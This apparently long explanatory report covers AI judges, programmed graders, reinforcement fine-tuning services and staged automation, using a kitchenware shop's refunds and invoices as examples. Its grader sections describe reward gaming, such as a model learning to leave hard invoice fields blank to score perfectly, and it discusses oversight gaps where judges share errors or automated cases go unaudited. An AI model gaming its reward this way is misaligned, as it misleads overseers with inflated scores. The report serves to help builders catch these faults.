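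Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, according to research reviewed in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). Replacing human raters with AI does not remove the pressure toward length. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training on human labels and 164 after training on AI labels. Adjusting for length removed more than half of each trained model's lead over the starting model. Specific criteria may limit this growth. Answers in the *Autorubric* run showed no clear trend in length, though the data were too noisy to rule out a moderate increase.

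A judge's preference for its own style is harder to establish, because its own answers may be better. One way to address this is to use questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had models mark other models' multiple-choice answers without giving them the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underestimated stronger ones. Writing quality could not explain this, since the models only chose between options. Judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves and rejected correct answers to questions they got wrong.

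Labels showing who wrote a text can also bias an AI judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that attributing a text to the judge or to another author can shift judgments in either direction. The shop can avoid this bias by leaving such labels out of the prompt.

### When judge and policy make the same mistake

Random errors by a judge slow training but do not usually send it in the wrong direction. Suppose a correct refund reply should score 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the judge reverses its verdict at random 10% of the time. Correct replies then score 0.9 on average and incorrect ones 0.1. The policy still learns to prefer correct replies, and more examples make the difference clearer.

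Suppose both models were trained on thousands of web pages about 30-day returns, and both wrongly apply that limit to faulty goods. The judge gives 1 to a reply that refuses the kettle refund and 0 to any correct reply the policy happens to write, so training makes the mistake more common, and more examples only speed this up. The judge could still agree with people on 90% of all replies if such cases were rare in the validation set.

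Models share errors more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, so using a more accurate judge may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

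Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

When two models both accept a false claim and reject the true one, comparing their verdicts cannot reveal the mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) calls these cases invisible shared flips. The study also tested reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, but the errors found this way were at least as correlated and harder to detect.

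### What mixed panels and fresh human labels repair

A panel of judges can correct for one model's peculiarities. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a smaller judge on the median score that several leading models gave for each criterion. If three models give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the median is 0.7, so the outlier has little effect. The median doesn't correct errors that all the models share, such as overlooking the same false statement.

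To measure how much a panel adds, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. They decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding any number of similar judges would raise it to no more than about 2.6.

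The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with an estimated 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. On items that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors came from seeing a contradiction where people saw none. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these verdicts may be defensible. But differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this dataset.

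*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shops, reports somewhat better results for panels. Its 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. A company that wants a second opinion therefore gains more from adding a model from another family than from giving its current model another prompt.

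Changing the type of AI judge may not reduce errors much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster systems called decision models. The language models made nearly all the same errors that one decision model had made with high confidence, even when set to reason at length. Both kinds of judge may share flaws from training or apply the criteria too literally, but some apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed and never wrote down. The study could not separate these causes.

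New human labels can reveal errors that a panel of models misses. People also make correlated errors, but in Kohli's data their judgments were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models' judgments. People can also check an answer against the shop's actual records. If the judge approves 92% of 10,000 replies, and staff who check a random 400 find that its approval rate is six points too high, the shop can lower its estimate to 86%. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model this way, which requires new labels whenever either changes substantially.

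Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. If the shop needed 1,000 labels without a judge, it would still need at least 500 with one.

Correcting a measurement also leaves the training reward unchanged. To fix the reward, the shop has to rewrite the rubric or retrain the judge on the cases it got wrong. Mixing human and AI labels may not help much. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to their human ones, the resulting policy was no better than one trained on human labels alone.

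### Who writes the principles and picks the test cases

People still choose the standard that an AI judge applies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and they thought a wider group should develop such principles in future. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, but its lead authors are people.

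A model can also draft criteria for the shop, but it may choose ones that are easy to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own rubric could write a few trivial criteria, so the researchers also scored its answers against a separate reference rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the pitfall criteria their models had written made no difference to the result. They suggest that writing useful ones requires predicting how a model will fail, which often takes human experience. For example, the shop's staff know that customers sometimes send an order number from a different shop, and they can add a criterion for it.

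People also decide which cases go into the validation set and whose labels count as correct. If the set contains only refund requests in English, the shop can't infer from a high score that the judge handles complaints in Polish well. The choice of labellers can matter just as much, since consumer lawyers might approve a judge that favours prompt refunds, while the shop's finance team might reject it as too generous.

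## Programmed graders for tasks with checkable answers

A program can score some outputs without a judge. If a model copies the total from a supplier's invoice, for example, the program can compare that figure with the correct one in a fraction of a second and return the result as a verifiable reward. Engineers use the term "grader" for anything that returns the score during training, whether it is a few lines of code or an AI judge.

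OpenAI sold this kind of training to businesses as reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* describes how early customers used it to train models to write code, extract facts from documents, and apply complicated rules.

A grader for code runs what the model wrote. It can compile and test a program, or run a database query and compare the results with the expected ones. Two very different programs can both pass, so nobody has to write a reference solution. Grading information extraction usually requires an answer key. For medical records, the key would hold the codes that expert coders chose from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. If the correct code were E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), a grader could give full marks for E11.9 and half marks for any other code starting with E11 (type 2 diabetes). Tasks that involve applying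 rules often end in a label, such as "allow" or "remove" for a social media post, and the grader compares it with the label that moderators agreed on.

A check covers only what somebody thought to test, so a program with a security hole can still pass.

### Four readings of one invoice

Suppose the kitchenware shop wants a small model to enter its suppliers' invoices. One of them is dated 3 March 2026, and the shop needs five fields from it: the number (4471), the date, the tax ($96), the total ($1,296) and the due date (2 April). The model has to calculate the tax and the due date, because the invoice shows tax on two lines, $60 and $36, and has "net 30 days" instead of a due date.

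The shop worries most about wrong payments, so its programmer writes a grader that rewards accuracy:

score = correct fields / fields filled in

During training the model reads the invoice four times.

| Reading | Correct | Wrong | Blank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gets everything right | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2. Enters $60 as the tax | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3. Leaves the tax and due date blank | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
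| 4. Gets the tax, total and due date wrong | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

The average score is 0.80. An algorithm such as GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so it reinforces reading 3 as strongly as the perfect reading 1. Reading 2 gets no reinforcement, although the model worked out the due date in it. If the other entries are right, filling in a difficult field can't raise the score and may lower it. The model can therefore learn to skip every field it might get wrong, until it enters only the invoice number and scores 1.00 each time. The shop's staff would then have to type in the other fields by hand, despite the perfect scores.

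The programmer repairs the grader by dividing by all five fields and taking off half a point for each wrong entry:

score = (correct fields − 0.5 × wrong fields) / 5

| Reading | Original score | Repaired score | Distance from the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

Now the complete reading gets the most reinforcement and the one with blanks gets none.

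As with Cursor's Tab suggestions, the size of the penalty determines how likely the model must be to get a field right before filling it in scores better on average than leaving it blank. If that chance is p, an entry scores p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, which beats a blank when p is above one third. In general, a penalty of c sets the threshold at c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 4 would train the model to leave a field blank unless its entry was at least 80% likely to be right. A low threshold is fine if an employee checks every entry. If the entries trigger payments, the shop would want a much higher threshold, at least for the total. With no penalty, a wrong entry would score the same as a blank, and the model would learn to guess.

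The shop could also use F1, a standard measure that OpenAI suggests for extraction. It combines precision (the share of entries that are right) with recall (the share of the invoice's fields that the model found). The original grader measured only precision. Reading 2 gets an F1 score of 0.80 and reading 3 gets 0.75, so F1 also closes the loophole, but the shop can't choose how heavily to penalize a wrong entry.

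The grader would soon show other faults on real invoices. Some suppliers charge no tax, and unless the grader accepts a blank for tax on their invoices, the model will learn to invent a figure. The grader also has to accept both "$1,296.00" and "1296". In *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide copied by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, Amazon's cloud business AWS advises customers to remove currency signs and commas before comparing numbers. But a German supplier writes the same total as 1.296,00. Removing the comma leaves 1.29600, so the grader marks a correct reading wrong.

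### When a grader can teach a model

One condition in OpenAI's guidance for this kind of training is that experts working separately, with the same information as the model, should reach the same answer. The shop's two bookkeepers might disagree about whether "net 30 days" runs from the invoice date or from delivery. If each of them wrote half of the answer key, the grader would mark the same reading right on some invoices and wrong on others. The shop has to settle the rule first and put it in the prompt.

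The grader must also work "without a person in the loop", because training produces too many answers for people to score. In a sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart*, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. AWS finds that models trained on small datasets often keep improving for six to twelve passes through the data. Training on 200 invoices, with 16 answers per invoice and six passes, would produce 19,200 answers, which an employee would need 320 hours to score at one minute each.

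A grader should give little reward for lucky guesses. If a model has to label posts "allow" or "remove", guessing at random is right half the time. If 90% of the posts are acceptable, always answering "allow" scores 0.9. OpenAI recommends balancing the examples, giving rare labels more weight, or splitting broad labels into finer ones.

Finally, the model must sometimes succeed, and its scores must vary, because GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every answer scores the same, whether they are all perfect or all useless. Suppose a pass/fail grader scores n readings of an invoice, each with an independent chance p of passing. The probability that they all get the same score is

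pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model reads each invoice 16 times with a pass rate of 1%, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 readings get the same grade, so the model learns nothing from most invoices. That chance is 44% at a pass rate of 95% and close to zero at 50%. If the model never passes, more sampling does not help.

Partial credit helps when no reading of an invoice gets all five fields right. A pass/fail grader then returns only zeros, while the repaired grader still scores a reading with four correct fields above one with two. OpenAI recommends smooth scores for this reason, but they don't help if every reading has the same mistakes. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* advises customers whose rewards are always zero to fine-tune on example answers first, and suggests that training may be unnecessary if rewards already exceed 95%.

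Partial credit can also be too generous. The AWS guide mentions a possible reward of 0.8 for a maths answer with partly correct reasoning and a wrong result. If invoices were graded this way, a wrong total could receive almost the same reward as the right one.

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives an example that combines a program with an AI judge. A model answers questions about a company's security with a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. The program checks the label, GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and each score counts for half of the reward. The judge receives the explanation but not the label, so an answer with the wrong label and a perfect explanation still earns 0.5. A customer who reads only the labels could be told "yes" about a protection that the company's policy never mentions. Multiplying the two scores would give any answer with the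 wrong label zero, but would also make useful rewards rarer early in training.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using and customising AI models, has offered reinforcement fine-tuning since December 2025. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer picks a base model and supplies prompts, which can come from stored logs. The customer then defines the reward by writing a grader in Python or giving instructions to an AI judge, and can start from one of seven templates. Bedrock runs the training and hosts the resulting model. The feature first supported only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and has since added two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

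OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner, because OpenAI supported it on only one model, o4-mini, and scheduled that model and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. A customer who had trained o4-mini to read invoices would lose the trained model but keep the prompts, the answer key and any grader written in ordinary code, and could use them to train another model.

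Microsoft made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available in May, but only to customers it approves (Microsoft, 2026). Google offers the method for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists graders based on functions, language models or the customer's own code.

A company can also download an open-weight model and run the training itself. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) shows how to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to call software tools correctly. *Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) reports that Google has built OpenRL to run the training loop on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers.

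Much larger models are also available. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, which customers can download and fine-tune. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, just loading it would take about 2.2 terabytes of memory, compared with 8 gigabytes for Qwen3-4B, which the kitchenware shop could run on a single graphics card.

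### Gains without a baseline

*Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (AWS, 2025) does not identify the tasks and test sets behind the figure in its title, or give the base models' scores. If the gain is relative, a model that was right 50% of the time would reach 83%, but one that was right 10% of the time would still get about five answers out of six wrong. AWS's later documentation gives the gain as "up to 66% on average", which is hard to interpret, because a figure cannot be both a maximum and an average unless AWS averaged several groups and reported the best one.

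Customer results have the same gap. Amazon quotes a Salesforce executive on an improvement of "up to 73%" over the base model in a test that AWS ran, but it doesn't give the base model's score.

AWS reports that in one of its own training runs, on grade-school maths problems, the average reward rose from about 0.5 to between 0.8 and 0.9. On problems kept out of training, it levelled off at about 0.88. The length of the answers fell from about 625 tokens to 400. The run is good evidence that the training works as designed, but it is weaker evidence about business documents. Current models also solve grade-school maths problems easily, so part of the early shortfall may have come from correct answers in the wrong format.

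The clearest before-and-after figures from business use come from Microsoft's own human resources department. In Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), an executive reports that the department's rate of successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. Microsoft does not say how many tasks there were or who judged success. Frontier Tuning also adapts the software around the model and tries several models before it returns an answer, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the rise. The outside customers that Microsoft quotes, including EY and Pearson, praise the product but give no figures.

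### A custom model or a stronger general one

The shop should test the trained model against a stronger general model with a good prompt, using the same unseen invoices, and compare accuracy, cost and speed. Even a well-documented gain over the base model would not show that training is the better choice. Microsoft (2026) advises customers to get the best results they can from prompts before any training, and to measure that baseline on 10 to 100 examples.

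Training makes the most sense for simple, very frequent work. Amazon argues that AI agents spend much of their time on routine steps, such as checking calendars, which a small tuned model can do faster and more cheaply than a large one. Microsoft says the property company CoStar fine-tuned a small Mistral model for searches on its site Homes.com because it was cheaper and quicker to deploy than the most capable models.

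The saving depends on volume. Suppose the answer key, the grader and the training cost $10,000 in all, and the tuned model saves two cents per invoice. The shop would break even after 500,000 invoices, which would take 139 years at 300 a month. A payments company that handles 50,000 invoices a day would break even in ten days.

A tuned model also goes out of date. The o4-mini version that OpenAI's customers trained dates from April 2025, and OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for 18 months later. A company with a tuned model has to train again to move to a better one, while a company that relies on prompts can switch as soon as one appears. Tessl reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, sees a market split between a few firms, such as Cursor, that train their models continually and most others, which improve the prompts, tools and tests around an unchanged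 model.

For a business the size of the shop, prompting a strong general model is almost certainly a better choice than training. Training becomes attractive when volume is very high, or when the documents must stay on the company's own computers and only a small model will fit there. Closed models generally cost more and allow less customisation than open models but are ready to use, while many in the industry consider open models less secure (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). The grader is worth building either way, because the shop can use it to compare prompts and general models as well as to train.

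### Specifying, testing and maintaining the grader

AWS promotes its service as needing no labelled data. This can be true of code, where tests replace reference answers, but an invoice grader needs the right total to compare against. The shop could avoid writing an answer key by checking only that the net amount plus the tax equals the total, but then a model that entered zero for all three would pass every time.

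People still have to read invoices to make the answer key. If two bookkeepers each spend five minutes on each of 200 invoices and then compare their answers, the key takes about 33 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements. This is roughly a tenth of the time needed to score every reading by hand, and the shop can reuse the key for the next model. Making the key also requires more judgment than scoring does, because an error in it affects the score of every reading of that invoice.

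Before training, the programmer should run the grader on answers whose scores are known. A perfect reading should get full marks, an empty one should get zero, and a correct total in an unusual format should still count. It also helps to grade the laziest answer that might score well. The shop would have found its blank-field loophole this way in a few minutes.

Small mistakes in a grader can seriously harm training. Microsoft warns that if a grader refers to a field by a name not used in the data, the job may "fail silently or score incorrectly". Suppose the shop's grader looks for "total_due", but the field is named "total" in the answer key. The grader would find no correct value, treat the field as absent from the invoice, and penalise every total the model enters, so the model would learn to leave the most important field blank.

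People have to read some of the outputs during training, because the same grader scores both the training examples and the examples usually held out to check for overfitting, so a loophole in the grader raises both scores. OpenAI's service saved the three versions of a model with the highest validation rewards, and if the grader had a loophole, those could be the versions that exploited it most. Microsoft describes a typical sign of trouble as a tool call that is wrong in meaning but still passes a pattern check. At the shop, a bookkeeper could compare 50 of the model's readings with the original invoices before each release and look at the blanks as well as the errors.

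Graders still need maintenance after release. Vendors retire AI judges as they do other models. Microsoft began offering three GPT-4.1 models as graders in April 2026, and later scheduled all three for retirement on 14 October. A customer who used one would have to choose a replacement and test it against people's scores again. A programmed grader has no retirement date, but it may need updating when the documents it checks change. If a supplier starts billing in instalments, with three due dates on one invoice, the bookkeepers have to decide which date the model should enter, and the programmer has to change the grader before the next training run.

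## Handing over from people to automation in stages

The kitchenware shop can automate part of a task by letting software handle the cases where it is reliable enough and leaving the rest to staff. Engineers call this selective automation. The shop can do this with labels, which it uses to train a model, and with actions, such as sending a refund or a message. Starting with labels is safer, because the shop can correct a wrong label before training on it, whereas a customer reads a wrong message at once.

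### Which labels need a person

A human check is worth paying for when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the price of the check. Suppose a check costs the shop $1. If a wrong label on a refund promise would eventually cost $40, a person should check every such label that has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong label on a reply's tone would cost only $2, the chance would have to be above 50%. The shop therefore needs to estimate how likely the AI judge is to be wrong on each case.

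Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study from Microsoft, get this estimate from a reward model:

1. GPT-4o labels every preference pair, and the team trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. A large gap in favour of the answer that GPT-4o chose means that the label fits the general pattern. A gap near zero, or in favour of the other answer, suggests a mistake.
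3. People label pairs from the suspicious end of this ranking. If the reward model disagrees very strongly with a label, the system reverses it without asking anyone.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern well. The cycle then starts again.

The team ran this on a random quarter of the data, then used the final reward model to label all of it. They trained policies on these labels with DPO and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the policies' answers with the starting model's.

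| Measure | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Share that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after targeted human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Policy's win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
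| Win rate, human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs for people to label mattered a great deal. On assistant replies, the same number of human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by only about one point.

The share of 6–7% is probably optimistic, though. The study's "human" labels came from two existing public datasets. Before the experiment, the team trained a reward model on all of these labels and reversed those that didn't match its predictions, 25% in one dataset and 20% in the other. This removed many of the labels that are hard for a reward model to predict. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so accuracy near 90% would be hard to reach against unaltered labels. A company just starting also has no full set of human labels to clean in this way. The advantage over random selection is better supported, because both methods used the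 same cleaned labels.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, divided the work similarly on a much larger scale. People verified part of a first batch of about a million pairs, and AI judges labelled the rest after reading similar pairs that people had labelled. A second stage with no human labelling brought the total to 26 million, so people checked less than 4%. In a test on the first round, filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points to the score from AI filtering alone.

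The gain also depended on what information and tools people had when labeling. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. When people also had written guidance for each case, a search engine and AI assistants, their labels raised it by 3.2 points. A company that needs only a few thousand human labels can spend much more time on each.

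### Finding the cases a judge gets wrong

A stronger AI judge can decide some of the uncertain cases that would otherwise go to a person. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends a pair of responses to the large model DeepSeek-R1 only when the reward model's uncertainty is high. This worked better than choosing at random which pairs to send. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a chain of three judges, each of which passes a comparison on if its confidence is too low. On public comparisons of chatbots, the chain judged 79% of cases, and its judgments matched people's in more than 80% of those. The two cheaper models handled 88% of the cases the chain judged. In a business, staff would judge the 21% of cases that the chain left undecided.

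A judge's stated confidence can be badly misleading. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had an OpenAI model predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions contained no information and its predictions were far off, but only 15 when the descriptions were detailed and its predictions were almost exact. Jung's team got better estimates of confidence by showing the judge examples of several annotators' choices, having it answer as each annotator, and measuring how well the answers agreed.

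Even a good measure of the judge's uncertainty combines uncertainty about what people would say with disagreement among people. More labels reduce only the first. Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of new labels, ranking cases by the estimated uncertainty that labels can reduce removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. Choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, which was not clearly worse than 15.0. The shop could start with this simpler rule and send its staff the kinds of complaint they have labelled least.

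Wayfair, an online furniture shop, tested routing on a real catalogue task, which was to decide whether a photograph meets the 11 rules for a product's main image. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that predicts, for each photograph, whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite will judge it correctly with and without lengthy reasoning. If both attempts will probably fail, the photograph goes to a person. Otherwise, the router uses lengthy reasoning only when the expected gain in accuracy justifies the cost.

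On 1,405 test photographs, the router sent 21.7% to people, and accuracy rose from 68–69% to 82.8%. But the 82.8% figure counts all the photographs sent to people as correct. Without them, accuracy is (82.8 − 21.7) / 78.3, or 78%, so the models still got more than a fifth of the remaining photographs wrong. The improvement came more from people handling the hard cases than from the models doing better on the easy ones.

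A simpler rule sent photographs to people when the model reported low confidence. It reached 82.0%, with people reviewing 20.0% of the photographs. The difference from the router is within the margin of error, although the router used less reasoning. Reported confidence helped with the photographs but not with the dice, so a company has to test it on its own task.

The errors also showed which rules were unclear. Both attempts failed on 17.4% of photographs when judging whether the product was the main focus, but on none when judging whether a person was in the picture. Staff may do more good by rewriting an unclear rule than by reviewing photographs under it. Lyu and colleagues recommend starting with strict thresholds, which send many cases to people, and loosening them as labels accumulate. They tested only one fixed amount of training data, so the results don't show how quickly a company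 can loosen the thresholds.

### T-Tech's four stages

Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, describe how T-Tech handed over part of the work in a bank's support chat. The bank's support staff, or operators, write to customers and also work through forms and procedures in an internal system. T-Tech can bring a new procedure to selective automation in about two weeks, in four stages:

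1. Logging. For at least a week, the system records what is on each operator's screen, the last 30 chat messages and what the operator does next. T-Tech then trains a policy, based on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the next action.
2. Copilot. The policy proposes each action. It can open screens and procedures by itself, but an operator must approve critical actions, such as sending a message or closing the chat. The operator either accepts the proposal or does something else, and the system records the correction.
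3. Calibration. A second model, the critic, estimates the chance that an operator would accept a critical action. The system carries out actions that score above a threshold and hands the others to an operator, who also checks the final step of every session.
4. Automation. If every critical action in a session scores above the threshold, the session can run to the end without an operator.

The critic starts as a copy of the same Qwen model. It reads the conversation, the screen and the proposed action, then outputs "accept" or "reject". The score is the probability it gives to "accept". Suppose the shop built such a system with a threshold of 0.9. If the critic gave 0.94 to asking the kettle's owner for the order number, the system would send the question immediately. If it then gave 0.6 to a proposed refund, an employee would take over.

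Both models learn from human feedback through supervised learning, not RLHF. The policy learns to copy what operators did, and the critic learns to predict what they would accept. T-Tech uses the critic's score only to decide whether an action runs, and doesn't train the policy to raise it.

T-Tech adds the corrections to the policy's training data as further examples to copy. Adding 40,000 of them to 170,000 logged actions raised accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on cases like those operators had rejected, and left it at about 71% on ordinary cases. T-Tech also tried preference training, with each correction as the chosen action and the policy's proposal as the rejected one. This lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.0% with DPO and to 68.7% with a related method.

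Borovkov and colleagues suggest several reasons. The pairs came only from difficult moments, so they did not resemble normal work. Operators had also often replaced a message with a click, so the policy could score well by choosing clicks more often in general. But accuracy here means matching what an operator did, which favours training by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training would have served customers worse.

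### Accepted suggestions and saved time

In copilot mode, operators accepted 87% of proposed clicks and 92% of proposed transfers to a colleague, but only 51% of written messages. A message gives operators more reasons to object than a click does, because they may dislike its tone, length or wording even if the facts are right.

Annotators read samples from 9,370 rejections to find out why operators had turned down the policy's proposals. They judged that the policy had made a mistake in 43% of cases. In 37%, the proposal was acceptable, but the operator preferred other wording, took an optional step or followed another permitted route. In 7%, the policy lacked something it needed, such as a picture the customer had sent. The rest fitted no clear group.

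Acceptance rates therefore understate how often the policy is right. If 37% of the rejected messages were also acceptable, about 69% of all proposed messages were good enough to send, rather than the 51% that operators accepted. A critic trained on these rejections learns the operators' tastes along with their corrections, so it will hand back some good messages. This wastes time but harms nobody. It is more dangerous when a busy operator accepts a wrong proposal without reading it, because the critic then learns that the mistake is acceptable. Studying rejections cannot show how often this happens.

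T-Tech measured the savings in three A/B tests:

| Comparison | Operator time per customer before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators alone, then selective automation | 227.37 s | 139.15 s | −39% |
| Scripted chatbot and operators, then selective automation | 124.67 s | 104.72 s | −16% |
| Operator confirms the final step, then no confirmation | 187.66 s | 150.13 s | −20% |

The paper gives the last saving as 25%, but 150.13 is 20% less than 187.66. The 25% is how much longer the work takes with confirmation than without it.

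In automation mode, 45% of sessions finished without an operator, and operator time fell by 39%. It would have fallen by about 45% if these sessions had been of average length and the others had taken as long as before, which suggests that the system mostly completed shorter sessions. The 45% also includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying to the system. Some of those customers had probably got what they needed, but others may have given up.

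Quality did not change significantly in any of the tests. Each day, trained evaluators scored, from 0 to 100, 400 random chats for each type of issue, without knowing whether the system had helped. This is a strong design, so a large drop in average quality is unlikely.

T-Tech's paper is inconsistent about which actions the system can take without human approval. According to the main text, the system can carry out any critical action that the critic approves, including sending messages, but according to the ethics statement, messages to customers require human approval. A session could hardly finish without an operator if someone had to approve every message, so the main text is probably more accurate.

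### Choosing a threshold

A threshold trades precision, here the share of automated actions that are right, against coverage, the share of all actions that the system automates. Suppose the shop's staff have checked 1,000 proposed actions and found 820 of them right. The critic's scores might divide them like this:

| Threshold | Actions automated | Right | Wrong | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
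| 0.5 | 850 | 740 | 110 | 87% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 700 | 644 | 56 | 92% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 388 | 12 | 97% | 40% |

The best threshold depends on how much a wrong action costs. Assume that a check by an employee costs $2 and catches every error. If a wrong action costs $40, the total is $4,700 at a threshold of 0.5, $2,840 at 0.7 and $1,680 at 0.9. Checking everything would cost $2,000, so the two lower thresholds would be worse than no automation. If a wrong action costs only $5, the totals are $850, $880 and $1,260, and the lowest threshold is the cheapest. The shop should therefore set a higher threshold for refunds than for questions about delivery. T-Tech's design also allows different thresholds for actions of different importance. The law may require a person to decide some cases whatever their score.

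T-Tech sets its thresholds by precision and gives 90% as an example target, which applies to single actions. If a session needs three critical actions and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

A threshold that just meets the target on past cases will often miss it on new ones, because it may have met the target by chance. Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They ran the experiment 1,000 times, each time splitting the data at random and choosing a threshold from 500 labelled cases. When GPT-4 was the judge and they chose the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled cases, agreement on new cases reached 90% in only 47.5% of runs.

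Their method instead requires the upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below 10%. It starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the bound would exceed that limit. With this method, their chain of judges met the target in 90.8% of runs and covered 55.7% of cases. GPT-4 with the simpler method was less reliable and covered only slightly more cases, at 57.7%.

At the shop's threshold of 0.7, the observed error rate is 8% and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 9.9%, so the threshold just meets a 90% target. If the shop had only 100 actions above the threshold and 8 were wrong, the bound would be about 14%, and the shop would need a higher threshold or more labels. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a newer method for AI judges, in which the user sets the acceptable error rate and the judge gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high. Any such guarantee depends on future cases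 resembling the labelled ones, so it can fail when the shop changes its refund rules or replaces the policy.

### Random audits of automated cases

Once automation begins, staff review only the actions that scored below the threshold. Their corrections show how the policy performs on hard cases, but not on the cases it handles alone. At Wayfair, the model without reasoning was correct on 40% of the photographs that the router sent to people but 68% of all photographs, so a manager who looked only at reviewed cases would have greatly underestimated its accuracy.

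The same gap can hide a serious fault. Suppose the critic gives a high score to a reply that wrongly applies the 30-day limit to a broken kettle. No employee reads the reply before it goes out or afterwards, so no correction reaches the next round of training, and the critic can keep giving the same mistake high scores indefinitely.

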